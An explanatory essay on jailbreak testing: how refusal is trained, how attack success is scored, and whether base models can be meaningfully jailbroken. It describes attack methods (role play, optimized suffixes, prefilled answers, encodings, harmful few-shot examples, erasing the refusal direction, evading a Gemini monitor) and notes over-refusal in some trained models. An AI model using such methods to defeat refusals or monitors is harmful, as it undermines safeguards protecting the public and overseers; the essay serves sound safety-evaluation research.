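# Instruction following and refusal as prerequisites for meaningful jailbreak testing

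## Training stages and what a jailbreak test measures

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further to follow instructions, and they also train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Users began trading jailbreaks online soon after ChatGPT's release, and researchers now test models against large collections of them.

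*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a request for "restricted behavior" by submitting an altered version of the request. Restricted behaviors are the ones that safety training taught the model to avoid, so the definition presupposes a model that has had such training. Developers also keep checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training, and many of them have had no safety training. Anyone with access can run the same attacks on any checkpoint, but what the result would mean depends on what each stage of training adds and how the test scores answers.

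### From pretraining to a finished assistant

Most developers publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI releases nearly everything about its Olmo models, including the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. It also released Tülu 3, an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. Olmo's training reuses parts of that recipe.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained their smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code, a stage called "midtraining", and on another 50 billion tokens that included long documents. The result is the base model. It has not yet been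 trained as an assistant, but it has already seen instruction data. The team included this data in midtraining because a mix with instructions and worked reasoning did better on every group of base-model benchmarks.

They stripped out the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. In a trial, a model midtrained with the template's special markers kept printing them in its answers, and its score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. That trial used the instruction data from Tülu 3, which contains refusals. A developer who midtrains on such data therefore shows the model examples of refusal before post-training begins.

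Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example requests paired with the desired answers. This stage introduces a large amount of refusal data. For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) drew about 12% of their SFT prompts from three safety datasets. Some of these prompts are plain harmful requests, and some wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, so the finished model has already been trained on known attacks. Others, such as questions with missing information, call for a different kind of caution. The datasets also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and Lambert and colleagues found that such contrasting examples helped prevent the model from refusing harmless requests (over-refusal).

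The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same request. Call the preferred answer $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$, and let $g(y)$ be the amount by which this stage has so far raised the logarithm of the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to the request. DPO adjusts the model to maximize the average of

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_c) - g(y_r)]\big)$$

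where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. In effect the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. It would be natural to assume that a safety pair sets a refusal against a harmful answer. In Olmo 3 that need not be so. For many pairs the team took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, whatever the two happened to write, so both could be refusals.

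Reinforcement learning comes last. The model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The tasks in both recipes are unrelated to safety. Tülu 3 uses mathematics and precisely worded instructions, and Olmo 3 adds coding and general chat.

| Stage | Safety prompts in Tülu 3 | Safety prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 110,983 of 939,344 (12%) | 110,295 of 2,152,112 (5%) |
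| DPO | 63,695 of a pool of 425,145 (15%) | 26,671 of 259,922 (10%) |
| Reinforcement learning | no safety category | no safety category |

The table slightly understates the refusal training in Olmo 3 Instruct, because that model starts from the SFT checkpoint of a sister model, Olmo 3 Think, whose training had already included its own safety prompts. Although the last row is empty, training on other things after DPO can still shift refusal behavior, and the measured safety scores do change.

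Following instructions and refusing are separate skills, at least in the sense that a developer can train one with much less of the other. When Lambert and colleagues removed the safety datasets from SFT, the model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while its score on a test of precise instruction following fell only from 72.8 to 71.0. The safety average stayed well above zero, likely in part because many of the remaining example answers came from OpenAI's models, which also refuse some requests. A model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse is called a helpful-only model.

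The differences show up most plainly when all three kinds of model get the same two inputs. One is a harmless question about removing candle wax from a tablecloth. The other is a mildly harmful request that Wei and colleagues use as an example, for the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Typical responses look like this:

| Model | Candle wax | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Continues the text: perhaps an answer, perhaps more household questions, as on a forum page | The same spread: a list of tools, a joke, a news item about stolen signs, a stranger's scolding |
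| Helpful-only model | Answers | Lists the tools |
| Finished assistant | Answers | Declines, often with a reason |

A base model's response depends heavily on how the input is formatted, and a base model that saw instruction data in midtraining is more likely to answer straight away. A base model can also produce a scolding reply that looks much like a refusal.

### The parts of a jailbreak test

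*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for testing jailbreaks. Researchers take a set of forbidden requests, rewrite them with an attack, submit them to a "victim model", and score its responses.

The requests come from published collections. StrongREJECT, a benchmark by Souly and colleagues, has 313 requests in six categories of harm. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote and collected 440, ten for each of 44 topics. Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the latest models of the major providers refused, and Wei and colleagues filtered one of their sets down to 317 requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer. The refusals of finished assistants therefore affect which requests researchers use to test an unfinished model.

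Attacks come in a few main types:

- Role play: the attacker asks the model to answer as a character who has no rules.
- Optimized suffixes: a search program appends a string of tokens to the request and keeps changing it until the model tends to comply.
- Prefilled answers: the attacker writes the first words of the model's own answer, in a willing tone, and lets the model carry on.
- Many-turn persuasion: the attacker starts with innocent questions and works up to the harmful request over a conversation.

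Other attacks hide the request in a code or in a language that the safety training hardly covered. Attacks also differ in the abilities they require of the target model. Role play requires a model that can follow an instruction consistently, whereas a prefilled answer requires only a model that continues text, which a base model is trained to do.

The researchers then sample one or more responses to each attacked request, and a judge labels them. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the resulting attack success rate as

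$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of harmful requests, $q_i$ is the $i$-th request, $y_{it}$ is the model's response to $q_i$ on attempt $t$, $K$ is the number of attempts allowed, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success. The bracket equals 1 if any attempt succeeds, so the rate is a share of requests, not responses.

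The result therefore depends on the number of attempts, $K$. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single try has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries.

The attack success rate needs a companion figure, the plain unsafe rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully when nobody applies an attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran 50 harmful requests with and without attacks on several small open models. Using a judge that looks for useful content, they found that an optimized-suffix attack succeeded on 34% of requests against a model called Vicuna-7B and on 28% against Qwen3-8B. The two models look about equally fragile. But Vicuna answered 24% of the same requests with no attack at all, and Qwen3 answered none, so the attack added ten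 points in one case and 28 in the other. (Ten points is only five requests here, so the exact gap deserves little weight.)

The rate of harmful answers to unaltered requests also depends on how many times each request is sent. Llama 2-7B gave no harmful answers when asked once. When the researchers sent each request 100 times, the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

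### Two kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches the response for stock phrases of refusal, such as an apology followed by "I cannot". If it finds none, it records a success for the attacker. A second kind of judge asks whether the response contains something that an attacker could use. StrongREJECT's judge is a language model with written scoring instructions. It decides whether the model refused, rates how specific and how convincing the answer is on scales from 1 to 5, rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and computes

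$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Suppose a model responds to the stop-sign request by repeating the question and then listing street names. The reply is incoherent but contains no phrase of refusal, so the first kind of judge counts it as a completely successful jailbreak. The second kind also records that the model did not refuse, but it gives the reply the lowest rating for both specificity and conviction, so the score is 0, a complete failure for the attacker.

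Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tested three models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when measured by phrase matching and 2.7% when measured by a usefulness judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model had misunderstood the task, but phrase matching counted each of these replies as a successful jailbreak. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also warns that such false positives inflate the attack success rate.

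Usefulness judges mostly match human ratings better than phrase matching does. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses and converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale. Phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average and tended to rank highly the attacks that people ranked low. StrongREJECT's judge was off by 0.01. The researchers found that phrase matching overstates success partly because attacks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so its responses are often empty even when it doesn't refuse.

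However, a low score from a usefulness judge doesn't show whether a model is careful or incompetent, which matters a great deal for unfinished models. Souly and colleagues point out that a model gives useful harmful information only when it is both willing and able to, and their score drops to 0 if either condition fails. *SORRY-Bench* goes further and counts any response without helpful content as a "refusal", whether or not the model declined anything.

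Other researchers separate these cases. Wei and colleagues use a separate label, "unclear", for responses that miss the point or show that the model did not understand. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) sample 20 responses to every prompt, discard the incoherent ones with a rule-based check, and then compute how often the model failed to refuse in the rest. These choices may change the result only slightly for a polished assistant, but they can determine it for a checkpoint that rambles half the time.

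All these procedures produce an attack success rate even when the model has no refusals to bypass. With a helpful-only model, the rate is high under either kind of judge, but the model's unsafe response rate is also high without the attack, so the attack has achieved nothing. Souly and colleagues included such a model, Dolphin, in their human study because few of their attacks worked on the other models and they needed some responses that were really harmful. With a base model, the rate could be almost anything. Aimless text would push it toward 100% under phrase matching and toward zero under a usefulness judge, but in neither case would the attack have tested a safeguard.

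## The case that jailbreak tests need a model that follows instructions and refuses

On the strictest view of jailbreak testing, a high attack success rate on a base model is not evidence of a weak safeguard, because the model has no safeguard. Few researchers argue for this view directly, but it follows from Wei and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak, and the makers of at least one large benchmark apply it when they choose which models to test.

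### Understanding, willingness and ability

The two conditions that Souly and colleagues set for a harmful answer, willingness and ability, take for granted that the model has understood the request. "Willing" is shorthand: it means that training has left the model likely to comply rather than decline. The chance of a harmful answer is then a product of three factors:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{understands}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{understands}) \times P(\text{able} \mid \text{understands, complies})$$

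Refusal training is meant to lower the middle factor, and an attacker uses a jailbreak to raise it again, but the same jailbreak may lower the other two. Suppose a model understands every plain request, complies with 5% of the harmful ones and answers competently whenever it complies. An attacker then writes the harmful requests in a code. The model decodes only 10% of them but complies with 90% of those it decodes, so the share of requests that get a harmful answer rises from 5% to 9%. The increase is small even though the safeguard has almost disappeared for requests the model understands.

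Wei and colleagues found an example of this when they wrote harmful requests in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded requests. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, the same as with no attack. It looks much safer on attack success rate alone, but 91% of its responses were "unclear", and it also failed on a harmless request in the same encoding. The researchers concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand such complex inputs.

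The harmless request is an easy way to check whether the model understands the attack. If the model answers it, understanding is not the obstacle. If the model's output is incoherent, the attack was too hard for it. If the model refuses, as Claude v1.3 did under role-play attacks, it is probably reacting to the form of the attack and not to the harm.

Inability is harder to deal with, because judges differ on whether it matters. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and compared eight of the judges that such papers use. They note that judging an attack can involve asking both whether the model did what the request asked and whether its output could cause harm. Their own labelling rule weighs these questions differently by topic. A response about weapons or hacking counts as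 a successful attack if it contains steps, even steps that would not work, whereas fake news has to be plausibly harmful.

The lenient rule seems better for testing a safeguard, because a model that tries to help with a weapon has failed to refuse even if it gets the chemistry wrong. The stricter rule would be reasonable for estimating the danger to the public.

### Why safety training fails under attack

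Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, one of which they call "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write an input that sets these aims against each other. For example, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, willing phrase. The instruction is harmless, so the model tends to follow it, and in ordinary text a refusal seldom comes after such an opening. With this attack, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of a set of 32 harmful requests. When the researchers replaced the cheerful phrase with a plain greeting, the rate fell to 6%, close to the 3% they measured with no attack.

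The other explanation is "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can have abilities that its safety training didn't cover. Base64 is the standard example. GPT-4 probably learned to read it during pretraining, and its safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests in that form.

Both explanations presuppose safety training. Without it, an instruction to open cheerfully has no trained refusal to compete with, and there is no boundary between the inputs that safety training covers and those it misses. The results for Claude v1.3 fit this well. Every role-play attack failed on it, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that its developer, Anthropic, had trained it to refuse harmful role play. The Base64 attack succeeded on 38% of requests. Which attacks worked therefore seems to have depended on which refusals Anthropic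 had trained. However, the researchers had no access to the training of either company's models, and they describe their confirmation of both explanations as indirect.

### Measuring the change under attack

If a jailbreak is something that defeats a refusal, it is natural to measure how much worse the model behaves under one. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) do this in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* for MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They send each harmful request to a model as written, then send it again rewritten as an attack, and have the same set of automated judges label all the responses. They call the difference between the two unsafe rates the "Resilience Gap". Across eight models with downloadable weights and 264 requests, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

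Maple and colleagues applied the strict view when they selected models and requests. They excluded base models from the start. They then ran about 12,000 candidate requests through 12 models and kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely, which suggested that the requests could draw out something harmful. From these they favored requests that most models had handled safely, to preserve "observable safety behavior for a jailbreak attack to target".

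The results by type of harm illustrate this reasoning. For violent crimes, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% without an attack to 16.67% with one. For sexual content, it fell slightly, from 20.31% to 17.67%. A category with a high starting rate has less room to rise, and Maple and colleagues note that the harms models refuse most often when asked plainly also have the most refusal behavior to bypass.

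Suppose researchers extend the comparison to a base model. They send 200 harmful requests to a base model that never refuses and to a finished assistant. The base model's harmless responses are all off-topic or incoherent, while the assistant's are all refusals. The assistant answers six of the requests without an attack, and it still answers those six under attack.

| Invented example, 200 harmful requests | Base model | Finished assistant |
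|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, no attack | 78 (39%) | 6 (3%) |
| Harmful answers under attack | 80 (40%) | 66 (33%) |
| Rise | 1 point | 30 points |
| Refusals, no attack | 0 | 194 |
| Share of refusals overturned | undefined (0 of 0) | 60 of 194 (31%) |

The attack barely changed the base model's behavior, but it removed 60 of the assistant's refusals. Even so, the base model looks weaker on raw attack success rate, at 40% compared with the assistant's 33%. The last row has no value for the base model because it had no refusals to remove, so the calculation would require dividing by zero.

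The rise is not enough on its own either. An assistant that went from 6 harmful answers to 8 would also show a rise of one point, which would be an excellent result. A reader also needs the plain unsafe rate, and preferably a count of actual refusals, to tell a model whose safeguards held from one that has none.

Three of the eight models in the benchmark gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that the model may have failed to interpret the rewritten request, the judges may have failed to decode the response, or the model may have recognized the attack and refused because of it. Their data are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Giving the model a harmless request rewritten in the same way, as Wei and colleagues did, would help show whether it misunderstood the harmful request or recognized the attack.

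The judges are a bigger worry. On a set of 859 responses labelled by people, the benchmark's judges passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of such errors. If $\alpha$ is the true unsafe rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

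$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags and FPR is the share of safe responses that it flags. With a TPR of 83.6% and an FPR of 37.9%, the reported rate should never be much below 37.9%, even for a perfectly safe model. The benchmark's reported rates are 11.08% and 18.65%. The judges must therefore have made far fewer false alarms on the benchmark's own responses than on the labelled set, and nobody knows how many fewer. If they made more of them on attacked responses than on plain ones, which is plausible because attacked responses are harder to read, part of the 7.57 points comes from the judges. The paired design is sound, but I would not lean on the decimals.

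### Models that follow instructions but rarely refuse

Some models meet only half of the strict view's requirement because they follow instructions but do not reliably refuse harmful requests. Mistral AI released Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small instruction-tuned model that rarely refuses, with no moderation mechanisms. Vicuna-7B is a milder case, having answered 24% of harmful requests without any attack in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. An attack on these models can still fail, for instance because they cannot decode the input, but a successful attack often produces an answer that the attacker could have got by asking directly.

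Adding refusals to a model takes little data. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained the base version of the same Mistral model on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples. They compared several wordings of the safety examples, and with each one the resulting model complied with no more than 8% of plainly harmful requests. The model trained with the most common wording, a stock refusal followed by a reason, complied with 1% of one set of these requests and none of another. On four collections that include jailbreak-style requests, the same model complied with between 6% and 21%. These collections contain different requests from the plain sets, so the results are not a paired comparison like the one in the MLCommons benchmark.

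Kim and Kim's main comparison does not include a version trained only on the general instructions, so it cannot show how much of the refusing came from the 256 examples. Lambert and colleagues provide better evidence on that point with their experiment removing the safety data from Tülu 3.

Kim and Kim's trained refusals were also rather crude. With the most common wording, the Mistral model fully answered only about half of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "shoot" in a question about photography. The researchers traced similar over-refusal in another model to the stock refusal phrase, because training on it seems to make a model react to surface cues. An attacker may get past such a model by rephrasing a request to avoid alarming words, but testers would learn little from this about a model that refuses on better grounds. At the extreme, a model that refuses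 everything would pass any jailbreak test, so Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

Models that never refuse are useful in jailbreak testing as a reference point. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes tests in which attackers rewrote harmful requests to slip past a monitor on Google's Gemini model. Because rewriting can easily make a request harmless by accident, the researchers obtained a baseline answer from a helpful-only version of Gemini. They counted an attack as successful only if it escaped the monitor and the response was at least as harmful as that baseline. The helpful-only model shows roughly what the system can do when it doesn't refuse, so a less harmful response means that the attack lost some of the original request's harmfulness. An attack success rate for the helpful-only model itself would have been of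 little interest.

### An early comparison of models with and without safety training

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, made an early direct comparison of attacks on models with and without safety training. Working at Anthropic, they had 324 crowdworkers hold conversations with AI assistants and try to make them say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attempts, without knowing which model they were talking to. There were four kinds of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters):

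- A plain language model, with one example conversation placed in front of the user's message so that it would behave as an assistant.
- A prompted model, with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.
- A rejection-sampling model, which drew 16 responses from the prompted model and offered only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful.
- A model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in this case to produce responses that the same scoring model rated highly.

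Ganguli and colleagues had to give the plain model an example conversation before anyone could attack it in this way. This gave it a rough ability to follow instructions. They then used the model as a control, as they should under the strict view.

Workers found the plain and prompted models about equally easy to attack. This surprised the researchers, because the longer prompt had reduced toxic output in their earlier tests with fixed inputs. Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack at every size, although the researchers thought it often avoided harm by being evasive. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and matched rejection sampling at the largest size.

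That last result appears in the harmfulness scores but not in the workers' own ratings of their success, which showed no clear trend with model size. The scores came from the same scoring model that the RLHF models were trained to score well on, so their good scores were partly a result of that training, as the researchers acknowledge. When reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, agreement about success was also low, at 0.32 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect.

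The study also had no condition without an attack. The plain model produced plenty of harmful text, but we can't know how much of it would have appeared if the workers had simply asked. Wei et al., Nguyen et al. and Maple et al. have since added that control, but on finished models, not base models. Other researchers have run safety tests on successive training stages of open models such as Olmo 3.

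Wan and colleagues took two finished assistants, both Llama chat models, and removed their refusals. They used a known method that erases the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. They compared this with an optimized-suffix attack on the same models, using 520 harmful requests. By human labels, the suffix attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests for one model and 5.0% for the other. Erasing the refusal direction raised the success rate by 58 to 91 percentage points over the suffix attack, depending on the model and the automated judge used.

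This is perhaps the best evidence for the strict view. The two models evidently understood most of the requests and could produce responses that the judges accepted as answers. Refusal had kept their responses harmless, so an attack on them did test a safeguard. However, people labelled only the suffix-attack responses, and the figures for the edited models come entirely from automated judges.

### Refusal as a matter of degree

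The best objection to this case is that refusal comes in degrees, and nothing marks the point in training at which a jailbreak test becomes meaningful. Even among finished models, Llama 2-7B looked safe on a single try and far less so after 100. The eight models in the MLCommons benchmark reliably refused requests about violent crime but were much less reliable on sexual content. If a rate of 20% without an attack doesn't disqualify a finished model, it is hard to see why it should disqualify a checkpoint.

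The plain unsafe rate also depends on the choice of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, in which models answered between 31% and 52% of the requests with no attack. Llama 2-7B answered the fewest, though it had answered none of Nguyen and colleagues' requests on a single try. Many of the 160 requests were innocuous, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps. A high plain unsafe rate can therefore mean that the model has weak safeguards or that the requests didn't deserve a refusal.

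A harder version of the objection concerns chance. A half-trained checkpoint might decline each harmful request half the time, at random. It would then refuse about 100 of 200 requests, and if the researchers sent those 100 again with no attack, it would answer about 50. An attack that overturned half of the refusals would therefore have achieved nothing, although that share looks more impressive than the 31% in the invented example above.

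Finished models have a version of this problem too. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study, unaltered, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses highly random. The model gave at least one successful answer to 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study had scored 88%, also with around 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference may mean little. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the best of many attempts show that the attack beats repeating the unaltered request.

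I think the objection succeeds against the claim that only a finished assistant is worth attacking, but it does less to weaken the reasoning behind that claim. If refusal is a matter of degree, then so is the amount that a jailbreak test can reveal, and researchers can measure that amount with ordinary statistics. In the invented example, the assistant lost 60 of 194 refusals, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 38% for the share of refusals lost. A checkpoint that refused only 10 of the 200 requests and lost 5 of those refusals would have an interval of about 24% to 76%. Researchers would learn something from testing the checkpoint, but very little, and they would need many more requests that it refuses.

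A sensible requirement is that the test model do more than yield a high attack success rate, though it need not be a finished assistant. It must refuse a fair number of the harmful requests when they are made without the attack, and still refuse most of those when asked again. It must also be able to answer a harmless request in the same wrapping as the attack. Some base models do decline harmful requests, and this argument doesn't rule out attacking those.

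## The case that base models already refuse and can usefully be attacked

Recent base models often refuse harmful requests posed in a conversation, which arguably makes them suitable targets for jailbreak tests. If a model refuses about half of harmful requests and hardly any harmless ones, an attack can remove that difference, whether or not the developer intended it. Developers also publish base models for anyone to download, so an attacker can use one without going through the finished assistant. And pretraining data now often includes instructions, assistant transcripts or even refusals written for training, so we can no longer assume that a base model has had no safety training.

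### How often base models refuse

In 2024, researchers sent 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection for testing jailbreaks, to three base models and a chat version of each. The base models were Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

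The 3% refusal rate on harmless requests matters as much as the 48% rate on harmful ones. If the base models had been declining at random, or rambling in a way that happened to trigger the phrase matcher, they should have "refused" both kinds of request about as often.

The 48% figure is rough because phrase matching misses refusals in unusual wording, which a base model is more likely to produce, and counts apologies for not knowing the answer as refusals. Greedy decoding also gives the same response every time, so the test can't show whether a base model would refuse again on a second, randomly sampled try. Llama 2-7B, a finished model, complied with most of Chouldechova and colleagues' requests within 50 random tries, and a base model would probably comply sooner.

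Even so, 48 refusals in 100 requests are enough to test an attack on. If an attack overturned half of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share overturned would run from about 36% to 64%, which is wide but usable. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), by other researchers, compares refusal inside models before and after post-training, building on the finding that base models refuse.

A follow-up test used Pythia 12B, an older base model with a public training corpus. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the template only labelled the user's and the assistant's turns. The researchers then put a system prompt before the conversation, describing a chat with an AI assistant that gives helpful and polite answers. Pythia refused 100% of the harmful requests with this prompt, even though it did not mention harm or refusal.

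In many of those refusals, the model said that it didn't know how to help or hadn't understood. Pythia also produced a lot of nonsense. The 100% figure has no matching rate for harmless requests, so it may reflect a model that has learned to decline harmful requests, or one that declines requests of any kind.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that appeared to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, mostly because it could barely write the language. Before any fine-tuning on Hausa, the model had a 100% refusal rate on 500 harmful prompts. But the judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low in quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts.

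### Where the refusals come from

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and people soon posted many of its answers online, including its refusals. A base model trained on later web text may be imitating these refusals when it declines a request. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 are both recent enough to have learned from such text.

Their developers may also have shaped the data more directly. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. If a filter removes pages that answer harmful questions, refusals make up a larger share of the remaining data. The Qwen team included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in Qwen 2's pretraining. They may have done the same for Qwen 1.5, though they published less about it. Either way, these are not base models in the old sense of models trained to continue ordinary web pages.

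A simpler explanation is that a base model predicts what the speaker would say next, and an assistant who receives a criminal request would probably refuse. The model should also predict that a villain's henchman would be more willing to comply. Some researchers doubt that explicit refusals are common enough in ordinary text for this explanation to work. One answer is that people online very often write that they can't help because they don't know how, which would also explain why base models claim to be unable to help.

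LLaMA 1 is the most useful case because its web data all dates from before ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so imitation of ChatGPT can't fully explain why base models refuse. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. The Gemma and Qwen base models often sounded like assistants already. Perhaps ordinary prediction explains why base models refuse at all, and assistant transcripts explain why newer ones do it so fluently. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request, and that alone might explain its style.

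To settle this, someone would have to retrain a model with the suspected text changed. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematical reasoning in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They took a word that often opens worked solutions in Olmo 3's midtraining data, replaced it with "chicken" throughout, and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model from an earlier checkpoint. When they began the model's answers to mathematics problems with "chicken", it solved 37.2% of the problems, compared with 2.4% for a model retrained on the unedited data. A base model can evidently pick up this kind of behaviour from midtraining alone.

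For refusal, the same researchers have only indirect evidence. When they started the base model's answer with an apology, its internal activations moved closer to those produced by refusal text in the training data. They did not remove that text and retrain the model.

### Making a base model follow instructions

A base model follows instructions unreliably, which makes it a poor target for many attacks, but examples in the prompt largely fix this. If the prompt contains several questions, each with a direct answer, then the likeliest continuation after one more question is another direct answer. The model's weights do not change. It samples its answer $y$ to a new request $x$ from

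$$p(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

where the $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the example questions and answers. Ganguli and colleagues used a single example conversation in this way to make their plain model attackable.

The examples also decide what kind of answer the model gives. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, tested five base models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters on 240 harmful requests. They tried several prompts, including one with no examples, one with a fixed set of well-behaved examples, and one in which the examples themselves answered harmful requests in detail. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities. One was "relevance", meaning how far the response did what the malicious user wanted, so that a refusal scores 1. These are some of the ratings for the base version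 of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters:

| Prompt | Relevance | Clarity | Detail | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.55 | 4.01 | 2.02 | 3.13 |
| Well-behaved examples | 1.22 | 4.99 | 1.49 | 3.29 |
| Harmful examples | 4.22 | 4.97 | 3.30 | 4.20 |

The model refused almost everything when given well-behaved examples. With harmful examples it complied, and its average score was higher than the 3.70 of a Llama 2 chat model that the researchers had fine-tuned on harmful data. The choice of examples had less effect on the 7-billion-parameter version, whose relevance score fell only to 2.52 with well-behaved ones.

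The average score doesn't measure risk, although the researchers treat it as if it does. A clear and accurate refusal scores well on clarity and factuality, so the model that refused nearly everything was rated slightly riskier than the one with no examples. Relevance and detail are better measures, and the harmful examples still made a large difference to those scores.

Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that developers have relied too much on base models' clumsiness as a safeguard. Jailbreaking a finished assistant can take skill or computing power, but prompting a base model with a few examples takes neither. They want developers to keep publishing base models, which companies and researchers build on, but to find defenses against such prompts that don't make the models worse or harder to adapt.

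That is a good argument for testing what malicious users can do with an openly released base model, but a weaker one for calling the test a jailbreak. The researchers write that base models "rarely reject user queries". If so, the harmful examples did more to supply competence and format than to overcome refusals. Their remark seems inconsistent with the 48%. The labels may be part of the reason, since their prompt without examples marked the turns as a query and an answer and didn't mention an assistant.

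Researchers could run a real jailbreak test with the same materials. They could start from the prompt with well-behaved examples, under which the 70-billion-parameter model refuses most requests, and measure how many of those refusals an attack overturns.

### Pretraining that includes refusals by design

Some developers now deliberately train models to refuse during pretraining, which gives an attacker an intended safeguard to test before post-training starts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this way. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and kept the text that scored 0. A language model rewrote moderately harmful text to explain the dangers, for instance as a conversation between a parent and a child. They used the worst text to create dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines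 and gives a reason. For variety, they often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations. They also turned the dialogues into articles of moral education.

Finally, they scattered a special warning tag through the harmful text. When SafeLM generates an answer, a modified search can look one token ahead and drop the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

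Ordinary safety tests are designed for models that answer requests, so Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as the openings of texts for a base model to complete. A base model with standard pretraining completed 44% of them harmfully, and the safety-pretrained one 11%. The researchers call these attack success rates, but "plain unsafe rate" would be more accurate because the test involves no attack. A model can also score well by going off topic. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reuses the test on base models immediately after pretraining.

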